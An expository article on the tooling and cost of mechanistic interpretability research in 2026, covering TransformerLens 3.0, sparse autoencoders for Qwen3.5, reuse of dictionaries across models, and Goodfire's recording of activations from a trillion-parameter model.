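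In April 2026, TransformerLens switched to attaching to existing model code with version 3.0, which runs Hugging Face's own implementation through an adapter, code that matches each architecture's parts to standard names. It supports 48 architectures, compared with roughly two dozen model families in version 2.0. Larson calls the support for Mamba and several hybrids "rough, proof-of-concept implementations".

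### Qwen3.5 before and after library support

*Qwen3.5-4B TopK SAE · Layer 18* (2026), a model card by the Hugging Face user caiovicentino1, reports that neither TransformerLens nor SAELens, a library for working with SAEs, could yet handle the Gated DeltaNet layers in a Qwen3.5 hybrid. To train the SAE without them, caiovicentino1 used a built-in Transformers option that returns the residual stream after every layer. This option would not have been enough to study the recurrent state.

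TransformerLens has since added an adapter for Qwen3.5, documented on its *qwen3_5 module* page. Decode Research's *qwen3.5-27b* shows that SAELens can load the Qwen-Scope dictionaries for all 64 layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Neuronpedia added another set of Qwen3.5 SAEs in May 2026.

Some older analyses still need changes. The adapter turns off folding scales into the weights, and TransformerLens' migration guide warns that methods for crediting each layer with its share of the output may depend on that folding. In Qwen3.5's attention layers, one matrix computes both the queries and a gate, and the adapter keeps only the query half for weight analyses. Neuronpedia's tool for browsing attention heads in Qwen3.5-0.8B covers only layers 3, 7, 11, 15, 19 and 23 because the other layers are recurrent.

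The earliest public SAE for Qwen3.5 that the card mentions came from Kroonen AI in March 2026. Alibaba released the first Qwen3.5 models in early 2026, so the delay was at most about three months. It would be longer if counted from Qwen3-Next, an earlier model with the same layout.

Researchers published at least six interpretability studies of Mamba in 2024, before TransformerLens supported it. Two of the studies also covered RWKV, and all six appeared at least 15 months before TransformerLens 3.0. The lack of library support may still have put off researchers who were less willing to write their own code.

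### What a new dictionary costs

Researchers usually have to train a new SAE for each model, because the directions an old SAE learned belong to a different activation space and may have the wrong number of dimensions. Training one small SAE takes little compute. Kroonen AI's *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B* (2026) took about four hours on a single consumer graphics card. *Gemma Scope* (2024) covers every layer and sublayer of two Gemma 2 models and selected layers of a third, and took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

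| Dictionaries | Training tokens per SAE | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one layer | 50 million | About 4 hours on one RTX 4090 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, one layer | 200 million | About 9 hours on one RTX PRO 6000 (author's estimate for another layer) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, one layer | 1 billion | About 36 hours on the same card (author's estimate) |
| *Gemma Scope*, more than 400 SAEs | 4 to 16 billion | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, and about 20 pebibytes of stored activations |

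Computing activations during training avoids having to store them. *Llama Scope* (2024) did this for an 8-billion-parameter model, which made it possible to train an SAE on one A100 graphics processor. Saving the activations first would have required about 2 terabytes of storage and a disk that reads at least 500 megabytes per second. However, the model has to compute the same activations again for each additional SAE trained at the same place in the model.

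Training on less data also saves money. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, cutting the data from 500 million tokens to 5 million barely changed how well one SAE design preserved the model's performance, but it lowered the score for automatic descriptions from 0.83 to 0.79.

### Reusing a dictionary on a related model

Researchers can sometimes avoid retraining when a new model is a modified version of an old one. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) applied an SAE trained on the base version of Gemma-2-2B to the chat version. Replacing activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.863 on the base model and 0.886 on the chat model. The SAE therefore worked almost as well on the chat model, but it wasn't very accurate on the base model, where the increase multiplies perplexity by about 2.4 if the loss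 is in nats. The test used web text rather than conversations, where a chat model is likely to differ more from its base model. Wang and colleagues found that reuse failed only at the deepest layer they tested in Dream.

Heavier retraining does more damage. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five rounds on text generated by the previous round's model. Control copies received the same amount of training on real text. On Pythia, an SAE trained before the first round did steadily worse on the model retrained on generated text than on the control. On Gemma, the damage was greatest in the late layer. This retraining was extreme, with Pythia's perplexity reaching 2.13 times the control's by the fifth round.

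Training the old SAE further on the new activations largely repaired its reconstructions. On Pythia, however, probes that read a concept from only a few SAE entries did not recover, while probes that used all the entries did. Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified autoencoder that has no sparsity rule. If W holds its directions and Q is a rotation, the rotated directions W′ = WQ reconstruct activations equally well, because

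W′W′ᵀ = W QQᵀ Wᵀ = WWᵀ

Suppose the first entry of a two-entry dictionary stands for sentiment, so a positive text has strengths (1, 0). After a rotation of 45 degrees, the same text might have strengths (0.71, 0.71). A probe that uses both entries loses no information, but neither entry now stands for sentiment alone. A real SAE's sparsity rule discourages some of these rotations, so this example shows only that the problem is possible.

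Kroonen AI trained a separate SAE on a version of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned to have a personality, and reports features unique to that version. Two SAEs trained on the same model can share less than a third of their features, so some of the features reported as unique may come from the SAE training rather than the fine-tuning.

### One shared space for several models

Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, propose translating activations from many models into one shared space, so that a single SAE or probe can serve them all. Each model m gets an encoder E_m into the space and a decoder D_m back out of it. Training aims for

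D_m(E_m(h_m)) ≈ h_m and E_m(h_m) ≈ E_n(h_n)

where h_m and h_n are two models' activations for the same text. The first condition preserves each model's information, and the second makes the models agree. To add a model, researchers train only its own linear maps into and out of the space, and about 10,000 matched text positions give nearly the full benefit.

Kim and colleagues built the shared space from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3, then added OLMo. Probes trained on the first four models had an average AUROC of 0.959 on OLMo, compared with 0.966 on those four. Mapping OLMo's activations into the space and back recovered 73% of their variance, compared with 96.7 to 98.1% when the researchers added any of the other models in the same way. This is probably because OLMo's vectors are longer than those in the shared space. An SAE in the shared space can't find features that the mapping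 has lost.

The researchers had also screened out models that didn't fit. They mapped each candidate's activations linearly onto Llama's and checked how often the result picked out the matching text from 4,096 options. The accepted models succeeded at least 90% of the time and the rejected ones at most 5%, so a new model may be almost entirely incompatible. All five models are transformers, so the study doesn't show whether a hybrid would pass. The probe for harmful requests that Bosco and Srinivasan moved from Llama to recurrent models is encouraging, but a full dictionary requires much more of the activation space to match.

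### Collecting activations from a trillion-parameter model

For the largest models, just recording the activations is a substantial engineering problem. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* (2026), by Anderson, Byun and Fross, is Goodfire's own account of how it recorded them for Kimi K2 Thinking, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters.

Goodfire wanted activations from one layer for 3 billion tokens. At 100 tokens per second, that would take almost a year. The company therefore modified SGLang, a program that serves large models efficiently. The techniques that make such programs fast also make activations hard to record:

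| Technique | Difficulty | Goodfire's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Joining unrelated texts into one long batch | Activations from different texts arrive together | Store a record of where each came from and separate them later |
| Splitting long texts into chunks | One text's activations arrive in several pieces | Work out each token's original position and join the pieces |
| Dividing the weights among eight processors | Each processor may hold only part of an activation | Record after the processors have combined their results |
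| Replaying a pre-recorded sequence of operations | Recording code is hard to insert | Do without this technique, which mainly speeds up writing new text |

Goodfire did not need the last technique because it prepared all the texts in advance, so the model could process many tokens at once instead of generating them one at a time.

Moving the data could also have slowed the work, because a graphics processor is idle while it waits for a disk. Goodfire copied each activation to a spare area of the processor's memory so that the model could keep running. A separate process then moved the copies to the computer's main memory, and another compressed them and wrote them to disk.

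Each machine had eight graphics processors and reached 14,000 tokens per second. Ten machines finished in six hours, or 480 processor-hours, and the compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used it to steer the model during reasoning. The post gives examples but no scores for the SAE's quality.

The difficulties in the table come from the model's size and the serving software, not from attention or experts, so a recurrent model of the same size would probably cause most of them too. Goodfire recorded only the residual stream, which doesn't show which experts ran.

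Few academic groups could repeat this. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues offer a shared service, NDIF, which keeps large models loaded and runs experiments that researchers send to it. In 2024 they surveyed interpretability papers and found that 60.6% of those published since February 2023 studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. This suggests that researchers need such a service, though the share may have changed since.

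### Findings that still need testing

TransformerLens 3.0 includes tests that compare each adapter's output with the original model's. These tests can show that the software works, but not that a method's readings are valid on the new architecture or that an old finding still holds.

Twenty-five entries in the Qwen3.5-4B SAE were identified as active around words such as "however" and "wait", but only one was tested by intervention, on three prompts. Suppressing it changed the text each time. Amplifying the five highest-ranked entries lowered the model's accuracy on 50 mathematics questions by eight percentage points (four questions). The author concluded that these entries represent the rhetoric of reasoning rather than calculation.

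The choice of layer may also have been wrong. Layer 18 of 32 is 56% of the way through the model, and the author says studies of dense transformers usually find reasoning features 50 to 60% of the way through. When the author later compared all the layers, activations for correct and incorrect answers differed most at layer 13. The average effect size was 1.39 there and 1.29 at layer 18, a small difference that could be noise. Training an SAE at layer 13 would take about nine hours, but showing that it was the better choice would require far more than 50 questions.
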